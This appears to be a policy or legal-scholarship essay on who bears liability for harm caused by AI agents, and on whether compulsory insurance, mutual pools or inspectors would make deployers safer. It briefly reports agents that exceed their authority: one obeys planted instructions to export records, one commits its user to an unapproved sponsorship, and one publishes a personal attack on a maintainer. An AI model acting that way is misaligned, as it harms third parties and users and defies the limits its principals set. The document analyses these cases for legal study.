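| Utah, since 2024 | Businesses that used generative AI | Breaches of the state's consumer protection laws |
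| Connecticut, since October 2026 | Employers | Discrimination claims |

California's law, AB 316, is the broadest, but Lee and colleagues note that it does not create strict liability and that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. The travel company could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose to export the records, but it could still say that it had limited the agent's access sensibly and that an attacker had found a flaw nobody knew about. Connecticut's restriction is part of SB 5, which Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, describes as the strictest rule on employers' liability in any state.

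### Suing the developer

The travellers could also sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to show what it did wrong in training or testing the model, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

Ramakrishnan would make this easier by borrowing a rule from product liability that treats certain malfunctions as evidence that the product was defective. If a model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or deliberate wrong, or clearly fell short of what people can legitimately expect of a safe system, the victims could take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. For example, if a model copied and sold card numbers without being told to, the travellers would not need an expert to explain how its training had failed. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had been careful.

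The rule helps less when a model obeys a planted instruction. If every model on the market sometimes does this, and the developer publishes how often its own model does, it is debatable whether anyone could legitimately expect better. A developer could then reduce its liability by warning its customers, even though the travellers never see the warning.

Product liability is the other route. People have been able to sue manufacturers they did not buy from directly since the early days of the car, when an American court allowed such claims against Buick. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this law can also apply to AI developers. A company that supplies a defective component can be liable for harm done by the finished product, so a developer might have to pay for harm done by an agent that someone else built on its model.

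Sharkey also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a US Supreme Court case about turbines that were sold without asbestos but became dangerous when another company's asbestos parts were added. The court held that the manufacturer could still have a duty to warn. By analogy, a developer might have to warn about dangers that arise only when a deployer connects its model to certain tools. The analogy is limited because the case concerned maritime law and the turbines needed the added parts to work, whereas a general AI model works without those tools.

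It is also unclear whether AI is a product. Courts have traditionally exempted services from strict product liability, and Sharkey lists travel agents among the professionals who benefited. The travel company might therefore argue that it sells a service, and the developer might argue that it supplies information or access to software. Sharkey would have courts ask instead whether a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early case over a 14-year-old's death, a federal court in Florida let several claims about a chatbot's design proceed but did not decide whether the company was liable.

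Even if courts accept that AI is a product, victims usually have to prove that it was defective. For a design defect, most American courts weigh the design's benefits against its risks, which is close to asking whether the developer was careful. For a manufacturing defect, such as a hairline crack in a bottle, the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help victims considerably, but a cracked bottle is defective because it differs from the maker's own design, and every copy of a model comes from the same data. A court would have to decide what data the developer should have used, which looks very much like a question about design.

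Herbosch argues more broadly that AI agents require adjustments to existing law rather than a new system. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice, for instance, where a patient might have died even with proper treatment. The comparison is persuasive about whether courts can decide AI cases but less reassuring about whether victims will bring them, since someone harmed by an agent, unlike a patient who knows which hospital treated them, may not know whom to sue.

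### Treating the agent like an employee

If the law made companies vicariously liable for their AI agents, as it does for their employees, the travellers would need to prove only that the agent had done wrong while carrying out its task, not that the travel company had been careless.

The American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin support part of this comparison. As Li summarises their 2024 essay, AI agents have no intentions, so the law assigns responsibility to their principals, the people or companies on whose behalf they act. The software therefore can't be held responsible, but it isn't always clear who should pay. The office manager gave the booking agent its task, the travel company gave it access to the records, and the developer shaped how it responds to instructions.

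One of Ramakrishnan's objections to making developers vicariously liable is what he calls the baseline problem. Courts decide whether an employee was careless by comparing them with a reasonable person, but they have no comparable standard for an AI system. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 bookings a day and sends two files to the wrong hotel. A clerk who made either mistake might seem careless, but no clerk could handle so many bookings with so few errors. A court would find the agent negligent if it judged each mistake separately, but might not if it considered the agent's overall record.

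Employers also escape liability when an employee abandons the job to do something unrelated, which lawyers call a frolic. The victim can then sue the employee, but an AI agent has no money to pay damages. In such cases, Yao would look for the point where the agent departed from its authorised task. If the agent changed its own goals without checking with the user, Yao would draw on the law of frolics and strict product liability. If the user set the goal and the agent chose the method, the court would look at who controlled what, as it does with independent contractors.

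In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to contact people and negotiate, but had never approved a large payment. Yao would use the log of the interaction to establish whether the sponsorship was ever part of their shared plan. This works well if the log is complete and the court can obtain it, but it does less for a third party whose loss came from a step the user had approved.

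A 2026 paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics addresses claims that require proof of intent. Its authors, Daniel Gervais and John Nay, call AI systems "phantom agents" because they act in the world but are not legal persons. According to Lee and colleagues, they argue that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, and could attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies behind it. They propose that courts consider five things:

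- how far the system went beyond its instructions
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to trust or depend on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- whether it operated in a risky setting or among vulnerable people

Yao describes a case where this approach might matter. In February 2026 a volunteer software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom and had not read the post before it appeared. The agent had gone well beyond what its operator specifically requested and had persisted after a setback, so the first two factors would favour treating the attack as intentional. But no court has adopted these factors as a test, and they don't settle whether the operator or the developer should be held responsible for the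 agent's intention.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles some of these questions. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for harm the product causes.

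The directive imposes strict liability on manufacturers, defined broadly to include a company that develops a product, has someone else make it, sells it under its own name or develops it for its own use. The travel company would therefore probably be the manufacturer of its booking agent. The developer could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component if the travel company built the developer's model into the agent and the model made the agent defective. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer, which could include one that retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

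Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but the directive makes this easier than in most American courts. A judge can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume that its product was defective if it does not. The judge must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

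The directive nevertheless does little for the travellers after a leak, because it covers only some kinds of harm to individuals:

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Causes an injury, including a medically recognised psychological one | Yes |
| Destroys a traveller's private photographs | Yes |
| Destroys a client firm's business files | No, because the firm used them for work |
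| Leaks passport numbers, which leads to fraud | No, if the loss is purely financial |
| Discriminates against a traveller | No, unless it also causes a covered kind of harm |

After a leak, European travellers would do better to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people to compensation for financial and non-financial harm from a breach of its rules. The travellers would have to show that the travel company broke those rules and that this harmed them. The company could then avoid paying only by proving that it was in no way responsible.

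Some deployers fall outside the directive. If a hotel subscribes to another company's agent, runs it under that company's name and does not substantially change it, the hotel is normally a user. Anyone injured because the hotel supervised the agent carelessly would have to sue the hotel under ordinary national fault rules.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would also have helped with such claims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Claims against careless users of AI therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

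### What contracts can and cannot shift

When several companies are liable under the Product Liability Directive for the same damage, each is liable for all of it (joint and several liability). American states differ, and some make each defendant pay only its own share.

The difference is large when one defendant has little money. Suppose a court holds the travel company 60 percent responsible for a $10 million leak and the developer 40 percent, but the travel company has only $1 million.

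| Rule | Travel company pays | Developer pays | Travellers' unpaid losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is liable for the whole loss | $1 million | $9 million | None |
| Each is liable only for its own share | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| Only the travel company is liable | $1 million | Nothing | $9 million |

A contract between the two companies can't reduce what they owe the travellers, who never agreed to it. The EU directive also prevents companies from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured customer. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada tried to rely on its contract with the customer but failed to show the tribunal the terms.

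Contracts can change who bears the loss once the travellers have their money. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses. For example, OpenAI's business terms make customers pay for certain lawsuits over their applications. A liability cap limits what one company can claim from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year.

A liability cap matters most to a deployer with money. Suppose a bank pays the developer $200,000 a year and is 60 percent responsible for a similar $10 million leak. If the victims collected everything from the bank, the bank could normally seek the other $4 million from the developer. If a cap at one year's fees applied to this claim, the bank could seek only $200,000 and would bear the remaining $9.8 million. The developer would then have less reason to fix its model, unless victims often sued it directly or banks could negotiate a higher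 cap.

An indemnity does little for the developer if the deployer cannot pay. If the developer had to pay $9 million for the travel company's leak, the travel company might owe it the full amount under their contract, but would have no money left to repay it. A developer that expected such losses would have good reason to refuse small customers, inspect their agents or demand proof of insurance. Making developers fully liable alongside their customers could therefore bring back the restrictions that liability was meant to replace.

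## Requiring deployers to carry insurance

A legislature could also require proof of insurance from every business whose agent could do serious harm. The case for this is that a deployer with too few assets to pay a judgment takes too little care and leaves its victims unpaid. An insurer has the money to pay them. It also has reason to charge careless deployers more, which gives deployers an incentive to take care even when they have little of their own to lose.

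Such deployers rarely want to buy enough cover. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. This person would spend 70% of the premium for full cover on losses they could never be made to pay. For the travel company and its $10 million leak, the share is 90%.

### How much cover would change the company's mind

Suppose that the travel company always has to pay after a leak, up to everything it owns, and that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. Having an employee approve each export still costs $150,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 4 percent to 1 percent. An insurer that can confirm that the company uses the approval step will charge 1 percent of the policy limit instead of 4 percent. Approval therefore saves the company 3 percent of the limit in premiums each year, plus an expected $30,000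 from the lower risk to its own $1 million.

| Policy limit | Premium without approval | Premium with approval | Total yearly saving from approval | Travellers' unpaid losses after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | None | None | $30,000 | $9 million |
| $1 million | $40,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $8 million |
| $4 million | $160,000 | $40,000 | $150,000 | $5 million |
| $9 million | $360,000 | $90,000 | $300,000 | None |

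Approval breaks even for the travel company at a policy limit of $4 million and is worth buying at any higher limit. At $9 million, the company has the same incentive to buy approval as a rich company that always has to pay.

The policy also affects whether the company runs the agent. With $9 million of cover and the approval step, the agent costs the company $250,000 a year: $150,000 for approval, $90,000 for the premium and $10,000 in payments it expects to make itself. This equals the agent's full cost to society, including the harm to travellers. Without insurance, the company expected to pay only $40,000, so it might have kept running an agent that did more harm than good.

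If the insurer cannot tell whether anyone approves the exports, it charges $360,000 for the $9 million policy either way. Approval then saves the company only the $30,000, so the company does not pay for it. If the agent earned $300,000 a year, the company would shut it down, even though the agent would have been worth running with approval that the insurer could verify.

Moral hazard could even make the company less careful than it was without insurance. Without insurance, spending $5,000 on tighter permissions saves the company $20,000 a year by halving the chance of a leak. If the law required $10 million of cover with no deductible, a leak would cost the company nothing, and an insurer that couldn't observe permissions would give no discount for tightening them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that the premium itself can weaken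 incentives, because a company that has paid $360,000 out of its $1 million has only $640,000 left to lose.

Shavell concludes that when insurers cannot observe care, it may be better to require a minimum level of assets than to require insurance. This would keep the company's own money at risk but exclude many firms that could afford the premium. A $5 million asset requirement would stop the travel company from running its agent, whereas a $90,000 premium might not. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* studied people who control how much harm an accident does but not how likely it is, and found that banning those who couldn't pay could be best. A deployer can partly control both by requiring approval and limiting how many records its agent can open.

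### What an insurer can see

Insurers can generally check equipment more easily than behaviour. The travel company could show its insurer the agent's permissions and a log confirming that an employee clicked to approve every export before it ran, but the insurer could not tell from the log whether the employee had read the request. Compulsory cover may therefore do more to tighten permissions than to improve human review.

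*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) studies how to turn records of an agent's behaviour, together with its setting and the customers exposed to it, into the loss estimates that an insurance contract needs. For now, insurers may be too trusting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap suggests that some insurers are crediting policyholders with precautions they aren't taking.

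The 3 percent saving is also high compared with premiums for existing insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts typical cyber insurance premiums at 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the policy limit, and premiums for covering technology companies' professional errors at 0.3 to 3 percent. At 0.5 percent, a $9 million policy costs $45,000, so no discount on it could pay for a $150,000 approval step. Premiums may be that low because large leaks are rare, in which case approval is worth less than the example assumes. But insurers may instead be underestimating the danger, in which case compulsory cover will pay victims but do little to prevent leaks.

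### Insurance depends on liability

An insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. As Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, premiums no longer reflect risk if companies escape liability for the harm they cause. If victims could collect after only 40 percent of leaks, the travel company would not pay for approval even with a $9 million policy, for the same reason the rich company would not. Requiring a higher policy limit would not help, because the policy and the company's own assets already cover the whole loss.

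Under a negligence rule, a smaller policy might be enough. If courts always accepted the approval step as reasonable care, insurers would charge companies that adopted it almost nothing, and the step would break even at a policy limit of $2.75 million. But compulsory insurance would then pay only the victims of careless companies, because a careful company's insurer would owe nothing.

Requiring insurance also does little about deliberate crime. Trout notes that injurers cannot buy insurance for intentional attacks, and a gang that uses an agent to break into hospitals would be unlikely to apply for a policy.

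### The car insurance model

The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares compulsory insurance for AI developers or deployers to compulsory car insurance, which guarantees victims some minimum protection. The comparison is natural because drivers, like deployers, can injure strangers who have no contract with them, and many drivers could not pay for a serious accident themselves.

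But a car has a number plate and an owner on a public register, so the police can check whether it is insured, and agents have no equivalent. The victim of a crash usually knows that it happened and which car was involved, whereas a traveller may never learn which company leaked a passport number. Insurers also have decades of claims data on drivers. A car behaves much the same from one month to the next, but a deployer can replace its agent's underlying model overnight. A driver rarely injures more than a few people at once, while the booking agent could expose 20,000 people.

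Some drivers ignore the law and go uninsured, so some US states also require drivers to buy cover against accidents caused by uninsured motorists, and some have funds for victims who cannot collect what a court has awarded them. A similar fund could help people harmed by an uninsured or unidentified agent, but it would not make anyone more careful. Trout gives the example of the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, whose main income is a fixed tax per barrel. The tax is the same for careful and careless companies, so it gives them no reason to prevent spills.

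### Three ways to require cover

A deployer might have to buy insurance because of a statute, a developer's terms of access or a customer's contract. Each reaches different deployers:

| Who requires the cover | Deployers it reaches | Deployers it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature | Those within its territory, whichever model they use | Anonymous ones and many abroad |
| The developer | Its customers, including those abroad | Those that use downloaded models or a less demanding developer |
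| The deployer's customers | Those that want the business of cautious clients | Those whose customers don't ask |

Of the three, only a statute can cover the whole domestic market. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests that regulators set a minimum level of insurance and let insurers charge more for agents with greater freedom to act. The law would also have to specify which losses the policy must cover. Otherwise, a company could comply by buying a policy that would pay nothing if its agent leaked records. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) questions whether the average mid-sized business realises that, since January 2026, its general liability policy may exclude AI losses.

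A developer could ask for proof of insurance when a customer opens an account, and suspend the account if the policy lapsed. This would combine insurance with developer control, but the insurer, not the developer, would have to judge how a booking agent should work. The requirement would also catch a shell company that could pass an identity check but had no money. Suing a foreign deployer would still be hard, but its insurer might be easier to reach.

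Making access conditional on insurance can be powerful, as it has been in shipping. Oil tankers need liability insurance to dock at nearly all the world's major oil terminals. When tankers carrying Iranian oil could not get it, they were unable to unload and Iran's exports plummeted, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. AI developers have less leverage than ports, because a deployer that fails the insurance check can download a model instead. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes certifying agents that act for people on online platforms, and suggests that high-risk providers might have to carry insurance or post a bond first. Certification could also restrict agents running on downloaded models, if websites could recognise uncertified agents and turn them away.

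A developer would set the minimum insurance limit to protect itself. It would want the travel company to carry $9 million in coverage if a court could make the developer pay whatever the company could not, but it might require no insurance if the law made only the company liable. A statute could avoid this by setting the minimum and requiring developers to check that companies carry it, much as a port checks a ship's papers.

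The travel company's corporate clients could also require it to carry insurance, especially if they feared lawsuits from their own employees. This needs no new law, and a client can ask for more insurance when it shares more data. But a small client may have no bargaining power, and no client has much reason to protect strangers. The person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list, for example, had no contract in which to demand insurance. Shavell thinks insurance requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's only victims are its own customers, because those customers can consider the risk before buying. But they can do so only to the extent that they know the risk, and this doesn't protect third parties.

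### Setting the minimum, and what it does to small firms

A low coverage minimum may achieve little, partly because it gives the insurer no reason to check the deployer's safeguards. Suppose it costs $30,000 a year to confirm that the travel company's employees really review exports. On a $1 million policy, their review reduces the insurer's expected payout by only $30,000, so the insurer gains nothing by checking. On a $9 million policy, it reduces the expected payout by $270,000, far more than the cost of checking.

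This supports part of Trout's case against a broad mandate that would include downstream deployers, set policy limits of around $100 million and permit many exclusions. Under such a mandate, Trout expects insurers to spread their attention over too many customers and learn what goes wrong mostly from claims. Trout also expects the largest AI firms to insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would do little to restrain them. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry very large policies for catastrophes. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

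Some of these objections matter less for ordinary deployers. The travel company is unlikely to own an insurance subsidiary, and a $100 million limit would be ten times the cost of its worst leak. The cost of inspecting thousands of small firms is a more serious problem.

The required cover should vary between deployers. Shavell shows that requiring cover greater than the possible harm leads people to take too much care. For people with few assets, the best minimum may be less than the full harm, because some could not afford the premium for full cover even though their activity was worth its risks. Businesses can often borrow against future profits, so Shavell favours full cover for them if insurers can observe their care. The deployer of an agent that only looks up flight times might need no insurance, while the deployer of one that can export a database might need millions of dollars of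 cover.

An insurance requirement could change what small firms build. The start-up with $200,000 would have to pay $98,000 a year for the $9.8 million of cover it needs, on top of $150,000 for the approval step. Its agent earns only $50,000, so it would have to drop the product or redesign it. Limiting the agent to records with which it could do only $50,000 of harm might remove the need for insurance.

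The oil industry provides some evidence of how required insurance affects small firms. In 2001 Texas required oil and gas producers to buy cover for environmental damage beyond what their own assets could pay for. The American Economic Association explains that insurers set premiums according to each firm's finances and safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and it may not have been worth its harm to society.

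On the question of deployers, the evidence from Texas oil wells is more persuasive than theory alone, because Texas also had many small firms that could escape liability through bankruptcy. But an AI agent, unlike an oil well, can be moved abroad, so a start-up could switch to a foreign server. New deployers also have no safety record to show an insurer, so a mandate may favour established firms even when newcomers are just as careful.

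### Insurers or hired inspectors

Private inspection is an alternative to compulsory insurance. Under several recent proposals, a government licenses "independent verification organisations", and AI companies choose one and pay it to check their safety. Connecticut's 2026 AI law creates a multi-year pilot in which the state can approve up to five of these organisations. Certification will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, but it failed in the 2025–26 session. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

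*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that insurers should assess the safety of AI companies. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. Haykel makes a similar criticism of SB 813 and adds that companies short of cash could skip a voluntary scheme. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay for the accidents if it approves a dangerous company. It could hire the same experts as a verifier, and the government would only have to set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent and followed standard rules of conduct.

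Weil's mandate covers developers, but the point about conflicts of interest applies equally to deployers. A travel company that could choose its own inspector would be tempted to choose a lenient one. Weil would also have insurers reassess a developer after major changes, such as releasing a model's weights. The travel company's insurer could likewise reassess the company when it first lets its agent make payments.

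The argument about cost applies less well to deployers. Weil says that an industry raising tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford the premiums. A large developer's premium could pay for a team of specialists, but the travel company's $90,000 premium could not. Its insurer would probably have to share tests of the underlying model with many other insurers and add a few simple checks of the company's own permissions.

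Deployers would also choose and pay their insurers, so they could still shop for a lenient one. Weil expects insurers that charge too little to lose out to competitors, because they lose money on claims. But Trout warns that insurers entering a new market may underprice deliberately to win customers and gather data. Their losses might not appear for years, and in the meantime careless deployers would get cheap cover. Weil accepts that making insurers bear the risk is not enough unless they have sufficient capital and the companies they insure share some of the costs, and that the most extreme catastrophes need other measures.

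### Pools owned by the companies they insure

If commercial insurers don't want to cover agents, companies could insure one another. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes mutual pools for particular industries, modelled on the clubs that shipowners began forming in 1855 to cover claims that traditional insurers avoided. Twelve such clubs now cover more than 90 percent of the world's large commercial ships.

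Afroze would start with pools in finance, healthcare and human resources, and would include both the companies that supply AI systems and those that deploy them. Membership might be voluntary at first but would become compulsory above certain thresholds, such as using AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Members would pay more if their systems affected more people and less if they followed good safety practices. Each pool might pay claims of up to $50 million itself, share larger ones with the other pools up to $500 million, and buy outside insurance for anything beyond that.

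Victims would claim directly from the pool without having to prove that anyone was at fault. Unlike compulsory liability insurance, the pool would pay people harmed by careful companies, and nobody would first have to divide the blame between a developer and a deployer. It should also save on legal costs. Shavell cites a 2002 report that found victims in the US tort system received only 42 percent of what defendants paid. A pool for travel companies might even compensate a traveller who knew that one of them had leaked a passport number but not which one, though Afroze does not go that far.

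The pool would then seek its money back from members that had been negligent or broken its rules. It could recover at most $1 million from the travel company, so the other members would bear the rest. Trout reports that mutual insurers tend to prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors, partly because members put pressure on one another. That pressure is probably weaker in a large pool of small firms. If 1,000 travel companies split a $9 million shortfall equally, each would pay $9,000, too little to make any of them watch how the others run their agents. The pool's managers would have to monitor members instead, and the suppliers and deployers on its board would decide how strict the monitoring should be.

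## Whether insurers make their customers safer

A pool member, like the holder of an ordinary policy, no longer bears most of the loss when its agent leaks records. Supporters of compulsory insurance expect insurers to make up for this by supervising their customers so well that insured deployers cause less harm than deployers who face only the threat of a lawsuit. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect.

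Suppose liability alone is enough to make the travel company strictly limit its agent's permissions, which holds the yearly chance of a $10 million leak to 2 percent. If the company then buys full cover, it may stop limiting them, and the chance of a leak will depend on what the insurer does.

| Situation | Yearly chance of a leak | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 2% | $200,000 |
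| Full cover, and the insurer does nothing | 4% | $400,000 |
| Full cover, and the insurer gets the company to tighten some permissions | 3% | $300,000 |
| Full cover, and the insurer gets an employee to approve every export | 1% | $100,000 |

An insurer that reduces the chance of a leak from 4 to 3 percent helps, but a leak is still more likely than if nobody had sold the policy. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who argued in 2022 that people expect too much of insurers, call this partial reduction damage control. Only the last row shows a net regulatory effect. The travellers are more likely to be compensated in every insured case, but that is a separate benefit.

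### What an insurer can do about a careless customer

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as regulators in 2012, and condensed it in an article for the Cato Institute. They argue that insurers have both the information and the motive to reduce harm. Once a customer has paid its premium, the insurer saves money on every claim it prevents. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and take customers from rivals. A government agency, by contrast, often inspects only a small sample of what it regulates and doesn't pay for the accidents it fails to prevent.

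Besides leaving the customer to pay a deductible, insurers have several ways to influence it:

| Tool | Example from another field | What it could mean for the travel company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based prices | Car insurers often take 20 percent off for an anti-theft transmitter | A lower premium for tight permissions |
| Inspection and advice | Pollution insurers send engineers to landfills | A specialist checks which records the agent can open |
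| Conditions | Cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication | No cover unless an employee approves exports |
| Refusal | Insurers avoid electrical equipment without a safety mark | No policy for an agent that can open the whole database |
| Claims investigation | Insurers cancel policies when customers lied on the application | No payment if the company never installed the approval step it described |
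| Safety research | Car insurers fund crash tests | Tests of which safeguards stop planted instructions |
| Lobbying | Car insurers campaigned for compulsory airbags | Support for a law that requires agents to keep logs |

Prices have an advantage over uniform rules from a developer or regulator because each deployer can weigh a premium discount against its own costs, which no one else has to know. If approving exports costs one deployer $150,000 a year and another $20,000, a $60,000 discount would persuade only the second to do it. Ben-Shahar and Logue add that insurers turn vague legal standards into specific instructions. A deployer that cannot tell what a court will regard as reasonable care could at least follow its insurer's checklist.

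Investigating claims costs the insurer little because it can accept what customers write on their applications and check only the applications of customers who later make a claim. But if the insurer cancels the travel company's policy after a leak, the travellers can again collect no more than $1 million. A law to protect them would probably have to make the insurer pay them first and then recover the money from the company. That would weaken the threat to the company, because it has so little to lose.

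Refusing cover can also backfire. CSIS describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", because they exclude AI losses instead of setting standards that customers could meet. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had reportedly approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests for such exclusions. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, is more hopeful and expects businesses to adopt stronger safety standards if insurers withdraw. That is plausible for a bank that doesn't want to risk its own capital, but the travel company could carry on uninsured unless the law or its clients required cover.

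### Why insurers may settle for less

Safety research is expensive and easy to copy. Suppose ten insurers each cover 100 of the 1,000 deployers that use one model. Research into which safeguards work would cost $2 million and save $5,000 in claims per deployer before a new model made the results obsolete. The industry would save $5 million, but an insurer that paid for the research alone would save only $500,000 on its own customers. If its rivals could copy the results, it would be better off not doing the research. Trout reports that Abraham and Schwarcz make this argument about competitive insurance markets, and that studies have found that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses.

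An insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm, for instance by encouraging a customer to keep no logs. This would also weaken the incentive to take real precautions. If the travel company and its insurer together bear the whole cost of a leak, having an employee approve exports saves them $300,000 a year and costs $150,000. If missing logs halved the chance that victims could prove their case, approval would save only $150,000, the same as its cost, and the companies would have no financial reason to add it.

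Something similar has happened in insurance against employees' lawsuits. Trout cites a 2015 study by Shauhin Talesh, which found that these insurers mainly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on creating a healthier workplace. Trout considers this kind of legal manoeuvring the worst way regulation by insurance can fail, and recommends clearer and stricter liability as a remedy. Without logs, it could still be unclear which company caused a leak, so deployers would probably also need a legal duty to keep them.

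Under a negligence rule, an insurer may not want safety standards to rise. Courts often judge a defendant by what others in its industry do. If most travel companies began to approve exports, those that didn't would look careless and their insurers would pay more claims. Trout therefore expects insurers to bring the worst customers up to the usual standard but not always to raise that standard. Some insurers also avoid giving safety advice because courts can hold them liable if it is bad.

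Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat go further in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), arguing that insurers as a group profit from continuing danger because safer customers need less cover. When insurers pay ransoms to hackers, for example, they help finance more attacks, which increase demand for cyber insurance. Other scholars dispute that insurers deliberately make the world more dangerous. Compulsory insurance would also weaken the motive, because customers would have to keep buying policies even after their risks fell.

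### When each side is right

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, tries to explain why insurers have made their customers safer in some industries but not in others. Trout asks what is wrong with a company's incentives before it buys insurance, and then whether an insurer has the means and the motive to correct them. This framework applies to any industry, although Trout uses it mainly to assess the largest AI developers.

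If liability, customers and self-interest already make a company careful enough, insurance can only make it less careful. Insurance is more useful when a company has too little money to pay for the harm it causes, underestimates rare disasters, expects the government to rescue it, or would have to share the benefits of safety research with competitors. Like Shavell, Trout sees less need for insurance when the likely victims are a company's own customers.

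By this test, a large bank's payments agent is a poor candidate. The travel company is a much better one because it bears only a tenth of the harm from a leak.

The second part of the framework is less encouraging for the travel company, because small policies seldom justify the cost of inspection. Ben-Shahar and Logue report a similar pattern in workers' compensation, where raising a firm's premiums after its own accidents has improved safety most clearly at larger firms. Insurers therefore have the least reason to supervise small deployers, which have the most room for improvement.

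Studies of insurance's effect on safety have reached different results. In a US study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. These drivers were already safer than average and had volunteered, so compulsory monitoring might work less well. However, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence in 2004 that having car insurance made drivers less careful. Their finding counts against using compulsory car insurance as a model, although insurers had fewer ways to monitor drivers then.

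Pollution insurance has had mixed results too. For frequent, minor pollution, some studies found that insured firms did more harm, while others found a small improvement. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from large accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, and the improvement among Texas oil producers after 2001 fits this pattern. Insurance might similarly reduce the risk from a booking agent that could leak 20,000 people's records, but only if the policy is large enough to give the insurer a reason to prevent a leak.

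### Electricity, anaesthesia and computer security

When electricity brought new fire hazards to American buildings, property insurers helped to found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. It studied the hazards, wrote safety standards and certified equipment that met them. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers came to use its mark to decide whether to cover equipment, and lawmakers later wrote the mark into law. Insurers thus set a standard for a new technology before the government did. They had some advantages that AI insurers lack. Fires are easy to notice, and a lamp that passed a laboratory test worked much the same way in a customer's home.

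The anaesthesia case has better numbers. Malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, and insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded with the Closed Claims Project. It collected confidential records of past claims, looked for common causes and published recommendations. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who followed them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 percent.

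Many people credit the project with much of this improvement. The figures alone cannot show how much the project contributed, because they don't compare doctors who took part with similar doctors who didn't, and medicine was also advancing in other ways. The project depended on a professional society whose members wanted to learn from one another's mistakes. Travel companies have no obvious equivalent, and may see each other's mistakes as a chance to win customers.

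Insurers have had much more trouble with computer security. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' overall risk. They expect insurers to have the same problem with many AI systems. Their argument is mostly about companies that make AI, but their examples include agents that place unwanted orders or transfer money incorrectly.

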